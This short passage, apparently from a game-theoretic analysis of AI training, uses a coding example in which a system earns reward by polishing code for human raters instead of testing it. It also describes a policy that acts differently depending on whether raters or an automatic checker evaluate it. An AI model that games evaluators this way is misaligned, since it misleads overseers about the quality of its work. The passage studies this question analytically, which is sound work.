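Training may also stop short of the best policy. In the coding example, polishing beats testing by only 0.06. If we assume only that training gets within 0.06 of the best payoff, the rationality relation allows both policies, and we can no longer tell from the diagram which to expect.

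Even perfect training does not determine how a system behaves in situations that never arise during training. Suppose human raters judge all the code during training, but afterwards an automatic checker approves only code that works. One policy always polishes, while another polishes for human raters and tests for the checker. Both earn 0.96 throughout training, but with the checker the first earns 0.6 and the second 0.8. Either policy is a best response, just as the firm in the job market can plan any treatment of graduates it never meets and still be playing a best response. Subgame perfection would require the second policy, but training never rewarded the system for learning to test because the checker was not used until afterwards.
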